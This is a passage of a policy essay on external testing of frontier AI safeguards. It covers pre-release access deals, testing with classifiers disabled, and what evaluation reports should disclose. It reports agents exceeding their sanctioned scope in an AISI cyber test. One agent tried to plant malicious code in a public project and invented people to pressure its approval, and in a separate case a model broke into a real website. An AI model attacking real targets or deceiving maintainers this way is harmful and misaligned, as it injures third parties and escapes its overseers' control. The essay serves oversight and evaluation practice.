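This is their own reading of the Code. If it is right, a developer could sometimes comply without showing an evaluator any logs or scores. They suggest the lowest level might suit a minor update or a model with little systemic risk. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current practice across the field as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared working definition of access.

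In June 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government early access to safeguards as well as models, for models that materially advance what AI can do in areas relevant to national security. Officials could test the safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. This improves on testing a model alone, which can't show what the safeguards will stop.

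A company can easily withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the UK's AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director later wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

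Reports about later models are less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats a Politico story, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models launched on September 22 and included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Neither company had replied to ITPro when it published. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

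On October 12, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI had received the ones reportedly withheld. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that the government had been working "to retain access", which suggests that the government did not take access for granted.

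### Testing with the safeguards off

A tester has to switch off some or all of a model's safeguards to measure what the model could do without them, or how much one of them adds. An AISI test in July 2026, which measured how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, showed what can go wrong. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

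AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

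AISI reports no comparison runs with the classifiers on, so the incident doesn't show that switching them off caused the behaviour. Open internet access gave the agents a way to reach real targets, and some tasks misled them into believing there was no permitted solution. A developer should therefore treat switching off a guard and allowing internet access as separate permissions. A tester who needs harmful answers to run through an output guard can get them from a model without tools or internet access.

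A promise that the test environment is isolated isn't enough either, so a developer can reasonably insist on checking the isolation before it lowers any safeguard. OpenAI (2026) describes another incident that month at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular meant to keep the models off the internet and had told them they had no access, but a configuration error left the connection open. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into.

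Monitoring is another reasonable condition. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began on July 25, but its general security monitoring did not flag them until July 28. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test might have flagged the actions three days earlier. AISI also admits that it once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Permission to test with safeguards off should therefore expire when a more capable model replaces the one it covers.

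AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could now resume most of its testing. The incident therefore delayed the tests AISI considered most sensitive by about two months.

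OpenAI has promised to review how it handles requests from outside testers for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review will also cover scope, isolation, passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. A tester who addresses each of these in the first request will probably get an answer sooner.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't interpret a test of a guard without knowing the conditions. Casper and colleagues make openness about access and methods one of their two main conclusions. The word "black-box" alone is not enough, because Charnock and colleagues use it even for tests in which the developer has disabled the classifiers. A report should give at least the following:

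- What the tester could see, including any logs, scores or policy documents.
- The versions of the model, the guard and its policy, and the threshold if the tester knows it.
- The date of each batch of requests.
- Which layers were on, whether each could stop an answer or only recorded flags, and whether account bans applied.
- What the developer's staff did, such as choosing a sample or running a query.
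- Who paid for the test, and what the developer could change or block before publication.

The tester should also keep a fuller private record showing which configuration each run used and who approved it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers a configuration error months later could identify which clients' tests it had affected. This is a practical concern because Irregular traced several companies' incidents to the same evaluation scenario.

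A hypothetical report might state that testers sent 300 harmful requests to version 4 of a model between March 2 and 13, with the input guard off and the output guard on at a threshold of 0.5. The testers could see the log records for their own requests but not the policy, and the developer had exempted their account from bans. From these conditions, a reader can tell that the test may support a claim about the output guard's recall but provides no evidence about the input guard. The reader can also tell that ordinary users running the same test might have been banned before finishing it.

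The developer's right of review needs the most precise wording. A developer can reasonably ask to see a report early, correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, as long as it has a deadline and the report marks what is missing. A right to change the conclusions or prevent publication is much more damaging, because it affects how readers should interpret every published report. Suppose five teams test a guard and two find serious failures. If the developer blocks those two reports, the public will see only the three favourable ones, all of them accurate.
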